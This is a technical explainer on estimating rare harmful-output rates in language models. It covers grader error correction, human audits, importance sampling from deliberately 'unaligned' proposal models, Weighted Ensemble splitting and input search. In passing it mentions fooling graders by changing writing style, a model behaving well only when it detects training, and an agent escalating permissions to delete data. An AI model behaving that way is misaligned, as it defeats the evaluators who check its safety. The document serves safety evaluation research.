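A comparison between two models can be unfair even if the grader is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on both models and the grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader flags 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones on the first model, but 90% and 30% on the second. If both models had five nines of reliability, meaning that only 1 in 100,000 attacks succeeded, the measured rates with the same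 grader would be about 16% and 30%.

### Correcting the measured rate

If *s* and *f* are known, solving the first equation for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests:

*p̂* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In practice a developer has to estimate *s* and *f* from human labels. Let *N* be the number of responses the grader scored, *m* the number of human-confirmed failures used to estimate *s*, and *h* the number of human-confirmed harmless responses used to estimate *f*. The standard error is then

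SE = √( *r*(1 − *r*)/*N* + *p̂*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m* + (1 − *p̂*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*h* ) / (*s* − *f*).

The middle term is negligible when *p̂* is tiny, so nearly all the labels should go to harmless responses. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem of having too few labels of this kind. In a survey of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

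For the model with five nines, a million graded responses, 100 confirmed failures and 10,000 confirmed harmless responses give a standard error of about 0.035 percentage points. That is 35 times the true failure rate, so the estimate is negative almost half the time. Reducing the standard error to the size of the true rate would take at least 12 million human-labeled harmless responses. People who read that many responses would find about 120 failures directly, so they would not need the grader.

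*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate a judge, which then grades unlimited responses, with using them to estimate the failure rate directly. By its formula, calibrating a judge that errs 1% of the time in each direction is better only if the failure rate is above about 1%. For a judge that errs 0.1% of the time, the threshold is about 0.1%, so calibration helps least at low failure rates, where the judge's errors distort the estimate most.

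A pass-or-fail test has the same difficulty. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of responses flagged, with an allowance for uncertainty about the grader. With the grader above, a true limit of one in 100,000 becomes a flagged share of 0.1009%, while a perfect model would have 0.1000%. Telling the two shares apart reliably would take more than 75 million graded responses, even if the developer knew the false-alarm rate exactly. Feng and colleagues use a limit of 25% in their synthetic example and caution that their approximations may be less precise for rare failures.

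Reusing one set of grader error rates for several models reduces the number of labels needed but can make a comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The judge could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful.

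An upper bound on the true failure rate doesn't require an estimate of *f*. False alarms can only raise the flagged share, so the true rate can't exceed *r*/*s*. In the running example that bound is 0.11%, which supports slightly less than three nines.

### Second graders, human review and audits

Checking the flags is cheaper than correcting the total. The first grader flagged 1,009 of the million responses, and a second grader needs to check only those, so it can cost a hundred times as much per response and add only a tenth to the grading bill. If the second grader confirms 90% of the real failures it checks and wrongly confirms 1% of the false flags, about 18 flags remain, and the measured reliability rises from 3.0 nines to 4.7.

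As with layered filters, weaknesses shared by the two graders would undo much of the gain. If the second grader wrongly confirmed half of the false flags, about 500 would remain and the result would be 3.3 nines. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests this is a realistic danger with adversarial outputs. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on outputs that all the other judges got wrong.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a stricter second stage, in which five judge models from different vendors re-examine each apparent success. A success counts only if at least four judges agree. This probably removes many borderline cases, but not errors that all five judges share.

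Agreement between graders can be reliable on other material. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), a study of risky combinations of add-on skills for agents, had two models review 200 flagged cases. They agreed on 159, and a human reviewer upheld all 159 verdicts. With results like that, people could concentrate on the 41 disagreements. A developer needs a human check on its own data to know whether agreement between its graders is reliable.

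Having people review every flag removes the floor if they judge correctly. At two minutes each, 1,009 flags take about 34 hours. Nine confirmed failures in a million responses give 5.0 nines. But if the reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the thousand false flags, they add ten failures and the result falls to 4.7. Experts disagree about such cases. OpenAI reports that the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses to people in mental distress agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

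Reviewing flagged cases doesn't measure the failures that the grader missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains why misses are harder to measure than false alarms. The flagged group is small, so reading a sample of it quickly reveals the share of false alarms, while any misses are scattered through a huge group that is nearly all harmless. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), people confirmed 77.2% of 600 posts that a model had flagged for revealing private information, and the analysis assumed that 1.7% of unflagged posts were misses. At those rates, if the model flagged only 1% of posts, missed disclosures would outnumber correctly flagged ones by more than two to one.

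A random audit of unflagged responses puts an upper limit on the failures the grader missed. If people read 3,000 of these responses and find no failures, the limit is 0.1% by the rule of three, or 1,000 misses per million, so the whole procedure supports only three nines. To lower the limit to 10 misses per million, people would have to read 300,000 responses without finding a failure, which would take 10,000 hours. Reading that many would be enough to show five nines without a grader.

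The unflagged group accounts for most of the uncertainty even at much higher rates. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes an audit of faulty reference answers in a database-query benchmark. People reviewed all 73 flagged questions and random samples of the rest. Three-quarters of the variance in the final estimate came from the group in which the automated checks found nothing wrong.

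*Who Is the Regression About?* recommends reading the unflagged responses that are most likely to be failures the grader missed. If the grader also gives suspicion scores, people could sample from the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged responses. Reading 3,000 of these would take 100 hours, and finding no failures would put an upper bound of about 10 on the misses among the 10,000. The other 989,000 unflagged responses would remain unread, so the claim of five nines would depend on the grader's scores being informative.

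The developer can also measure the grader's sensitivity on known failures. If the grader catches 90 of 100, the lower 95% limit on its sensitivity is about 82%, and using that figure instead of 90% changes the result by less than 0.1 nines. The check takes little work once the developer has 100 failures, but these may be more blatant than the ones the grader misses in practice. Eiras and colleagues found that a change in writing style could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 66% would change the result by only 0.13 nines, so the check is good enough for ordinary traffic, but not against someone deliberately trying to fool the grader.

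## Estimating rare failures by sampling from a model altered to fail more often

Even a perfect grader would spend nearly all its time on harmless answers because failures are rare. If a prompt's failure probability is one in 10,000, about 95% of tests that sample 500 answers will find no failures. Importance sampling can give a usable estimate from the same number of answers. The tester samples from a proposal model, which is a copy of the original altered to fail often, and then weights each answer to correct for the alteration.

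### Weighting each answer

Fix one prompt. Let *M*(*y*) be the probability that the original model writes the answer *y*, and *Q*(*y*) the probability that the proposal model writes it. Let *h*(*y*) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. The per-prompt failure probability is then

*p* = Σ *M*(*y*) · *h*(*y*) = Σ *Q*(*y*) · [*M*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)] · *h*(*y*),

where the sums run over all possible answers. The second form is an average over the proposal's answers, except that each failure counts as *M*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*) instead of 1. So the tester draws *N* answers from the proposal, grades them and computes

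*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *wᵢ* · *h*(*yᵢ*), with *wᵢ* = *M*(*yᵢ*) / *Q*(*yᵢ*).

Someone with access to both models can calculate the weights exactly. A language model assigns a probability to every token (fragment of text) it might write next, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Over many repetitions, the average of *p̂* approaches the true *p* for any proposal that can produce every failure the original model can.

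Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000 and the altered model fails half the time. Of 500 answers, about 250 are failures. If the alteration made every failure 5,000 times as likely, each failure has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is four nines. Its standard error is about 4.5% of the rate, or 0.02 nines. Plain sampling would need about 5 million answers to be as precise.

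Real alterations raise some failures much more than others, so the weights vary. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the resulting error into two parts:

(standard error / *p*)² = (1/*N*) · [(1 − *r*)/*r* + χ²/*r*].

Here *r* is the share of the proposal's answers that are failures. The chi-square term χ² measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failures, and it is zero if every failure becomes more likely by the same factor. With *r* at one half and χ² at 24, the standard error after 500 answers is 31% of the rate, or 0.14 nines. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 answers to match that.

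### Failures that the proposal rarely produces

The danger is that χ² may be large without the tester knowing. Suppose a fifth of the original model's failures are harmful from the first sentence, and the other four-fifths begin with a warning and then help anyway. The proposal produces the first kind in half of its answers but the second kind only once in 100,000 answers.

In 99.5% of tests, the 500 answers include none of the second kind. The estimate is then close to 0.00002, or 4.7 nines, although the true figure is 4.0. The 250 observed failures all have the same weight, so the calculated standard error is again about 4.5%. In the other 0.5% of tests, one answer of the second kind appears. It has a weight of 8 and raises the estimate to about 0.016, which is 160 times too high. The average over all tests is correct, but nearly every individual test underestimates the failure rate while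 showing a small standard error.

For safety work, underestimating a failure rate is worse than overestimating it. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that underestimates can leave real failure modes undetected, while overestimates create false alarms or misdirect auditing effort.

The estimate is never negative and is right on average, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of tests. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower limit on the failure rate, even with a bad proposal. For example, an estimate of 4.7 nines means, with 95% confidence, that the model has at most 6.0 nines. There is no matching upper limit on the failure rate, so importance sampling is better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe.

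### Weights over hundreds of tokens

Uneven weights are much harder to avoid with long answers, because an answer's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token. If the original model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many samples this costs. Let *D* be the average, over the original model's failures, of

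ln [ *M*(*y*) / (*p* · *Q*(*y*)) ].

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of the original model's failures is from that of the proposal's answers. If the logarithm stays close to its average, about *e*^*D* samples are necessary and sufficient for a good estimate. With many fewer, the estimate is probably too low. For plain sampling, *D* is ln(1/*p*), so the rule gives the expected 1/*p* samples. For the proposal that raises the probability of every failure by the same factor and fails half the time, the rule gives 2 samples.

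Since *D* adds up over tokens, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length. If each token contributes 0.02, answers of 100 tokens need about 7 samples, but answers of 500 tokens need about 22,000, more than the 10,000 that plain sampling would need for a rate of one in 10,000. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates the threshold for rare events and derives from it an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

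### Effective sample size and its blind spot

The usual check on the weights is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ *wᵢ*)² / Σ *wᵢ*².

The effective sample size (ESS) is meant to approximate how many answers from the original model would give an equally precise estimate. If 250 failures have equal weights, the ESS is 250, but if one of them has as much weight as the other 249 combined, the ESS is about 4.

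Computing the ESS over all the answers can be misleading when failures are rare. Plain sampling has an ESS of 500 out of 500, because every weight is 1, yet it will probably find no failures at all. A proposal that fails 99% of the time and raises the probability of every failure by the same factor has an ESS of only about 5, because its roughly five harmless answers have weights near 100. Yet its estimate is ten times as precise as that of the proposal that fails half the time. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the problem to the approximations behind the formula, which remove any dependence on the quantity the tester wants to estimate. Computing the ESS over the failures alone avoids this particular problem.

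The effective sample size (ESS) doesn't help with failures that never appear in the sample. In the example with two kinds of failure, the ESS over the observed failures is 250, but the true figure, which accounts for the unseen kind, is below 0.01. The ESS formula can't return less than 1 however bad the proposal is, so it can't detect an estimator with infinite variance. Elvira and colleagues add that the formula uses only the weights and ignores how varied the samples are. A sample of 250 copies of one failure would therefore score as well as a sample of 250 different failures. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) says that a low ESS is a symptom of malfunction, but a high one doesn't necessarily mean the method is working.

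The estimated standard error has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis used 100 tosses of a fair coin to estimate a quantity they knew to be 1 for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated error stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even when the estimate was still far off. They suggest instead sampling until the largest weight is below, say, 1% of the total. That check is less likely to miss a bad estimate, but the example with two kinds of failure still passes it, because each of the 250 weights is only 0.4% of the total.

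A tester can alter the model in several ways and check whether the estimates agree. Agreement is reassuring only if the altered models are unlikely to all miss the same kinds of failure. Plain sampling from the original model is a more dependable check when failures are common enough to find that way. In the same example, 100,000 plain answers would contain about 10 failures, compared with the 2 expected from the low estimate.

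### Requests that fail only after thousands of answers

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful answers from five openly available models. They first measured how much a small sample misses. They gave each model 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark once, with no jailbreaks added and with the model always choosing its most likely next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers per request at an ordinary level of randomness, for a total of over 3 million answers per model.

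| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are shares of requests, and even a request with a failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted in the right-hand column. The column still matters for a service with millions of users, and it can change which model looks safer. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 answers per request it did so for more requests.

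With 10,000 answers per request, a single mistake by the grader, a small fine-tuned model, can cause a request to be counted as unsafe. A false-alarm rate of 2 in 100,000 answers would be enough to produce Olmo's 17.9% with no real failures. If false alarms were equally common for all five models, they couldn't account for much more than 17.9% for any of them, so most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B would be genuine. But the grader's false-alarm rate can vary with a model's style of refusal.

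### Choosing the proposal by the cross-entropy method

To build the proposals, Angell and colleagues shifted each model's internal activity so it refused less often. A stronger shift produces more failures but also moves the proposal further from the original, which makes the weights less even. They therefore varied the strength of the shift, how much of an answer the altered model writes before the original takes over, and how far to blend the two models' probabilities. Handing over to the original model helps with long answers because every later token has a ratio of 1. Blending ensures the proposal can produce anything the original can.

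The ideal proposal is the original model restricted to its own failures. Every sample would then be a failure with weight *p*, and one sample would give the exact answer. Drawing from it is as hard as the original problem, so they looked for the settings that came closest, using an established technique called the cross-entropy method. They drew *k* answers from a random mixture of settings, weighted each by its ratio *w* for that mixture, and scored every candidate setting φ by

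−(1/*k*) Σ *wᵢ* · *h*(*yᵢ*) · log *Q*_φ(*yᵢ*).

The score is low when a setting gives high probability to the harmful answers that the original model is most likely to write. Every setting is scored on the same batch of answers, so testing another one requires recomputing probabilities but no new sampling. The researchers chose one proposal using a tenth of the requests, then applied it to all of them. A kind of failure that none of the settings produced would not affect the score.

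Most estimates from 1,000 answers per request from the proposal agreed with those from 10,000 plain answers. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples and being able to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They ran a similar test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts on two of the models, with 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer trait.

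The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, where the method would be most useful. One failure in 10,000 plain answers gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 5.6 nines, which is only weak confirmation of an estimate of 4.0. The main comparison also excluded requests with no failures among the plain answers. If a request's true failure rate is one in 100,000, about 90% of runs of 10,000 answers contain no failures and are excluded, and the rest overestimate the rate by at least a factor of ten. The results are good evidence for the method up to about three nines and suggestive evidence at four.

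Some of the published estimates go far beyond that. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated failure probability was 5 in a trillion (11.3 nines) for the original wording and 0.15% (2.8 nines) for the worst rewording. The first estimate could easily be too low despite looking precise, and checking it by plain sampling would take an impractical number of samples. The effect of rewording is better supported. In a test of 100 requests with 100 plainly sampled answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the same request in other wordings, and Angell and colleagues use estimates for many wordings to forecast the risk from queries outside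 the test.

### How grading errors affect the weights

Even with importance sampling, false alarms put a floor under the measured failure rate. In the first worked example, the proposal produces 250 harmless answers, each with a weight of about 2, while each failure has a weight of 0.0002. One false alarm among the harmless answers would add 2/500 = 0.4% to the estimated failure rate, lowering the measured reliability from four nines to 2.4. If 0.1% of harmless answers set off false alarms, about 22% of tests would contain at least one.

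However, these mistakes are easier to find than in plain sampling because a flagged answer with a weight 10,000 times that of the others stands out. A person could read the ten flagged answers with the largest weights in a few minutes, which would usually catch the errors that most affect the estimate. This check catches only false alarms, so missed failures still lower the estimate, just as they do in plain sampling.

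### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues designed their method, Iterative Unalignment, to work when nobody has yet seen the failure. It trains a copy of the model to produce the failure and uses that copy as the proposal. They train on a separate signal that is informative even when no failure occurs, because yes-or-no verdicts on the answers would nearly all be no at first, making them useless for training.

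In their main tests, the event was the appearance of a chosen word fragment in the text. The signal was the log-probability the model gave that fragment, averaged over all positions, whether or not the model wrote it. For a more realistic failure, such as an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data, they suggest a signal for a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command. A signal that also favours harmless behaviour wastes some samples, but leaving out some kinds of failure is worse, because training may then make those kinds rarer in the proposal than they should be, as in the example of the warnings.

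Training on the signal alone tends to concentrate the proposal on a few easy ways to fail. The method therefore maximises the average of

*S*(*y*) − λ · *R*(*y*),

where *S* is the signal and *R* is a penalty for departing from the original model. At each token, *R* compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token (as a KL divergence) and adds up the differences along the answer. The multiplier λ sets the strength of the penalty. If it is too low, the weights become erratic and the estimates far too low, and if it is too high, failures stay too rare.

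The method adjusts λ after every batch of 128 answers, using the ratio of ESS to the number of answers. While fewer than 10% of the answers are failures, it calculates this ratio over the whole batch, with a target of 0.5%. Once failures reach 10% of the answers, it calculates the ratio over the failures alone, with a target of 10%. The penalty gets stronger when the ratio is below its target and weaker when it is above. Training stops after 300 batches, and the tester then draws fresh answers from the finished proposal and weights them in the usual way. Yang and colleagues stress that the ESS is only rough feedback and can't show that the proposal covers failures nobody has observed.

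### Tests down to one in a billion

A method for measuring nine nines is hard to check, because plain sampling would need about 100 billion answers to measure such a rate to within 10%. Yang and colleagues therefore chose events whose rates they could calculate another way. When the event was the appearance of a word fragment, they ran the original model normally and added up the probability it gave to the fragment at each position until the fragment first appeared. Every run contributes to the estimate, even if the fragment never appears. With about a million runs, the standard error for the rarest events was around 1%.

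The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. Most events required a single fragment, 10 required three words together, and 63 required a profanity score above a threshold. The rarest had a probability of about one in a billion.

They measured error in orders of magnitude, or nines, as the absolute value of log₁₀(*p̂*/*p*), and reported the 95th percentile over repeated estimates. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. This measure is better than the usual squared error relative to the true rate, which gives an estimate of zero a score of 1 and an estimate ten times too high a score of 81, so that a method that always missed the failure would look respectable.

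On GPT-2 Small, for events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, estimates from 128 answers sampled from the trained proposal had an average error of 1.2 nines on this measure. With an error of that size, a true value of eight nines might be estimated as anywhere from 6.8 to 9.2. That range is wide, but 128 answers from the unaltered model would almost certainly have included no such event.

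Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 answers to reach a target of one nine of error on 50-token texts, for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. Plain sampling needed 92 million. Training takes up most of Iterative Unalignment's time, so the reduction in computing time is smaller, about 950-fold, from 24 days to 37 minutes on one graphics processor. Across the three text lengths tested on GPT-2 Small, the average reduction for events this rare was more than 800-fold at every level of accuracy plotted.

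For commoner failures, training isn't worth the cost. These are the results for three words that had to appear in a given order in 10 tokens of text, again with a target of one nine of error:

| True rate | Nines | Samples saved | Computing saved, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26% | 2.6 | 12-fold | None (59 times the cost) |
| 0.010% | 4.0 | 113-fold | None (2.4 times the cost) |
| 0.0030% | 4.5 | 388-fold | 1.4-fold |
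| 0.00058% | 5.2 | 1,020-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 0.00013% | 5.9 | 2,090-fold | 35-fold |

The break-even point is between 4 and 4.5 nines. When the three words could come in any order, the largest saving in computing was only 11-fold, because the proposal had to cover every ordering. Harmful answers can take far more forms than the orderings of three words, which is a reason to expect smaller savings on real failures.

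The tests also differ from the use of current models in other ways. The texts were at most 50 tokens long, and only 10 on Gemma-2, where the errors were generally larger. The appearance of a chosen fragment also provides a nearly perfect training signal, because the event and the signal concern the same token. Nobody has an equally good signal for a failure such as giving real help with a weapon. When Yang and colleagues used a proposal trained for one word on events that allowed alternative words or required extra ones, the error grew with the mismatch.

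### What each method needs

| | Angell and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights, to shift internal activity and compute token probabilities | Weights, to train a copy and compute token probabilities |
| Example failures | Needed to choose the proposal | Not needed, but a suitable training signal is |
| Failures tested | Harmful, sycophantic or invented answers | Chosen words and high profanity scores |
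| Rarest rate checked | About one in 10,000, against a noisy reference | About one in a billion, against a reference good to about 1% |
| Reported saving | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | More than 800 times less computing below one in 10 million (GPT-2 Small) |

The savings in the last row aren't directly comparable, because plain sampling needs more samples as failures get rarer, which makes any good alternative look better. Yang and colleagues did not run the other method on their events. They argue that the method needs example failures, and that finding these is itself a rare-event problem when the failure rate is one in a billion. This objection is weaker at the rates Angell and colleagues studied, where the altered models readily produce harmful answers.

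The method of Angell and colleagues is more practical for a developer who wants to measure harmful answers at three or four nines, because it needs no training and they tested it on harmful answers. Iterative Unalignment has much stronger evidence at seven to nine nines, but for events unrelated to safety. Neither group tested agents or models that reason at length before answering. Angell and colleagues give a correct formula for conversations of several turns, in which the weight is a product over all the model's replies, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the whole conversation.

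### Testing without token probabilities

An outside tester who can only send prompts and read answers can't use either method, because calculating the weights requires the probability that the original model would have written the answer sampled from the proposal. Without these weights, the tester can still use an altered setup to see what failures look like, but can't estimate the original model's failure rate from the altered one's. In the first worked example, those rates are one in 10,000 and one half.

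Some versions of this method would need only partial access to the model. If the developer's interface let testers submit any text and returned the model's probability for each token, a tester could use a different model as the proposal. The importance weights would probably be very uneven, since two separately trained models assign different probabilities to nearly every token. Angell and colleagues suggest that future work look for proposals that need only the output probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's answer.

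Another option is to sample only from the original model but devote more of the sampling to partial answers that seem more likely to end in failure, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. This method requires an interface that can continue a partial answer, which many chat services don't offer.

A tester who has only a chat window has to use plain sampling, which is affordable for a single prompt at moderate failure rates. At the prices in Broadwater's example, collecting enough failure-free answers to support four nines would cost about $2.50 for one prompt and about $800 for all 313 requests. At seven nines, one prompt would cost $2,500 and the full set nearly $800,000. An outsider who wants figures at that level has to persuade the developer to run the estimate, and should ask for the individual failures and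 the weight of each as well as the final rate.

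## Estimating rare failures by splitting runs and by searching over inputs

Splitting leaves the model unchanged and copies the runs that seem to be heading towards failure, whereas importance sampling alters the model and then corrects for the alteration. *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020) traces splitting to unpublished work by John von Neumann during the Manhattan Project and says researchers mostly forgot it until the 1990s. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), the first published uses of splitting were 1950s studies of particle transmission and the shapes of polymer molecules.

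### Six stages of one in ten

Suppose a shield has six layers, and one in ten of the particles that reach a layer gets through it. If *A*ₖ is the event that a particle gets through layer *k*, the chance of crossing the whole shield is

*p* = *P*(*A*₁) · *P*(*A*₂ | *A*₁) · … · *P*(*A*₆ | *A*₅) = 0.1⁶,

or one in a million. A plain simulation of 1,000 particles would almost certainly show none getting through. With splitting, about 100 of the 1,000 cross the first layer. The simulation then makes ten copies of each, gives every copy a tenth of the original's weight, and lets the copies continue with fresh randomness. Repeating this at each layer keeps about 1,000 particles in play throughout.

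If the particles in each stage were independent, the standard error would be √(6 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000)), or 23% of the rate, which is 0.1 nines. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million particles to match that precision. The real error is somewhat larger because copies of the same particle share a history.

Depth in the shield is a natural measure of progress, but an unfinished answer from a language model has no such measure, and the grader gives a yes-or-no verdict only at the end. The tester therefore needs a score for how close a partial answer seems to failure. If the score is poor, the tester copies the wrong partial answers, and splitting can do worse than plain sampling. Sudden failures are especially hard to catch this way. For example, an answer that reads like a refusal until its last paragraph would get no extra copies.

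### Weighted Ensemble sampling, step by step

Liu and colleagues adapted Weighted Ensemble sampling, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate molecules binding to each other. The method works on one fixed prompt. Take 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01:

1. **Extend.** The original model adds some tokens to each partial answer.
2. **Group.** The tester sorts the partial answers by how risky they look. Say that 95 look harmless and 5 look risky, so the groups have total weights of 0.95 and 0.05.
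3. **Copy or merge.** Each group gets 50 places. A random draw fills each place with a partial answer from that group, with chances in proportion to weight. The risky answers get about ten copies each, while more than half of the harmless ones disappear.
4. **Share out the weights.** Every place gets an equal share of its group's weight, which is 0.019 for the harmless group and 0.001 for the risky one.

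The cycle repeats until the answers are complete, and the estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that fail. If ten of the copies with weight 0.001 fail and no other answers do, the estimate is 1%. After several rounds, some weights are far below 0.01, so 100 answers can be enough to detect a failure rate of one in 100,000.

The estimate is right on average however the tester forms the groups. Consider a partial answer of weight *w* in a group of total weight *W* with *n* places. It fills each place with probability *w*/*W*, and each place carries a weight of *W*/*n*, so the expected total weight of its copies is

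*n* · (*w*/*W*) · (*W*/*n*) = *w*.

The grouping cancels out. Extending the answers adds no bias either, since the original model writes every token.

*The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically exact* (Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman, 2008) showed that this also holds for processes that depend on their whole history, as text does. In one test, a random walker avoided places it had visited before. Weighted Ensemble estimated its chance of reaching a distant wall at 10.865% (±0.015 points), and plain simulation estimated it at 10.854% (±0.004). The results still agreed when the number of groups changed at random during a run.

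But the grouping matters a great deal for precision. Let *V* be the variance, within a group, of the partial answers' true chances of eventually failing. Each round of copying and merging adds

Σ *W*² · *V* / *n*

to the variance of the estimate, where the sum runs over groups. A good score therefore doesn't have to predict the failure probability. It only has to put partial answers with similar prospects together.

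### Gains over plain sampling

In their main test, Liu and colleagues had a model with 33 million parameters continue children's stories, and counted a continuation as a failure if a classifier scored it as highly toxic. For one opening, about a million plain samples gave a failure rate of 1.24 in 100,000, or 4.9 nines. Each Weighted Ensemble run used 14,336 samples. The gain in this table is the number of plain samples that one Weighted Ensemble sample replaces at equal precision.

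| How the partial stories were grouped | Runs that returned zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 91% | 0.18 |
| By toxicity score | 6% | 0.38 |
| By internal activations, later by toxicity score | 3% | 2.16 |

The toxicity score works poorly on its own because the first words of a story that will turn toxic are usually harmless. The model's internal activations seem to contain earlier signs of toxicity, so the best version first clusters partial stories by their activations, then switches to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint.

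A twofold gain is modest, and the standard deviation of a single run was still 1.6 times the failure rate. But a rough estimate is much more useful to a tester than a zero, which plain sampling with the same budget would return about 84% of the time. On the same opening, the spread that Liu and colleagues report for Angell and colleagues' importance sampling implies a gain of about 0.6. Liu and colleagues also rank methods by how close their average estimates came to the reference rate. This is weaker evidence because the reference rate is based on only 13 failures, so its 95% limits run from 4.7 to 5.2 nines, and nearly all the averages fall within them.

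The second test used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,024 answers per run. These are the results for Llama, next to the standard deviation that 1,024 plain samples would have:

| Category | Reference rate | Weighted Ensemble | Its standard deviation | With plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 0.52 points | 0.50 points |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 0.76 points | 0.60 points |
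| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.07 points | 0.16 points |

Weighted Ensemble came closer to the reference rates than two importance-sampling methods with the same budget, but there were only five runs. Plain sampling would have done at least as well in the two more common categories. Weighted Ensemble helped with the rarest failure, at 2.6 nines. This fits the theory, but testers most need help with much rarer failures.

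A more distinctive advantage of Weighted Ensemble is that its samples can be reused if the definition of failure changes later. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity cutoff on finished runs, which raised the reference rate from 0.0044% to 0.029%. The old Weighted Ensemble samples gave estimates of 0.029% to 0.033%. Samples from the importance-sampling methods, which had concentrated on the original kind of failure, gave only 0.011% to 0.012%. Since graders and cutoffs change often, reusing old samples could save more work than the twofold gain.

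### Failures that depend on which input arrives

Weighted Ensemble deals with the randomness in a model's answers to one prompt. In the opposite case, the model always answers the same input in the same way, so the only randomness is in which input it receives. Wu and Hilton (2024) first stated this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Given a model, a precisely defined distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, they ask how to estimate the property's probability when plain sampling would never find it. They are motivated partly by the possibility that a model behaves well only when it detects that it is in training. A tester could define a distribution broad enough to give some small probability to every input the model might receive in use, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output.

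Their tests were much simpler than that, using transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a chosen token becoming the model's top prediction. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. About 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind supplied the reference rates, which ranged from five to nine nines. Each method could use up to 65,536 model runs.

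Two of the methods search for inputs that cause the event and then apply importance weights. Independent-token search changes the probability of each token *x* at position *i* from *p*ᵢ(*x*) to

*q*ᵢ(*x*) ∝ *p*ᵢ(*x*) · e^(*s*ᵢ(*x*)/*T*).

Here *s*ᵢ(*x*) is roughly how much the token raises the model's score for the target on average, and *T* controls the strength of the change. This method overlooks tokens that matter only in combination. Random-walk search accounts for combinations by working with whole inputs. It replaces one token at a time and spends more time on inputs where the target's score is high.

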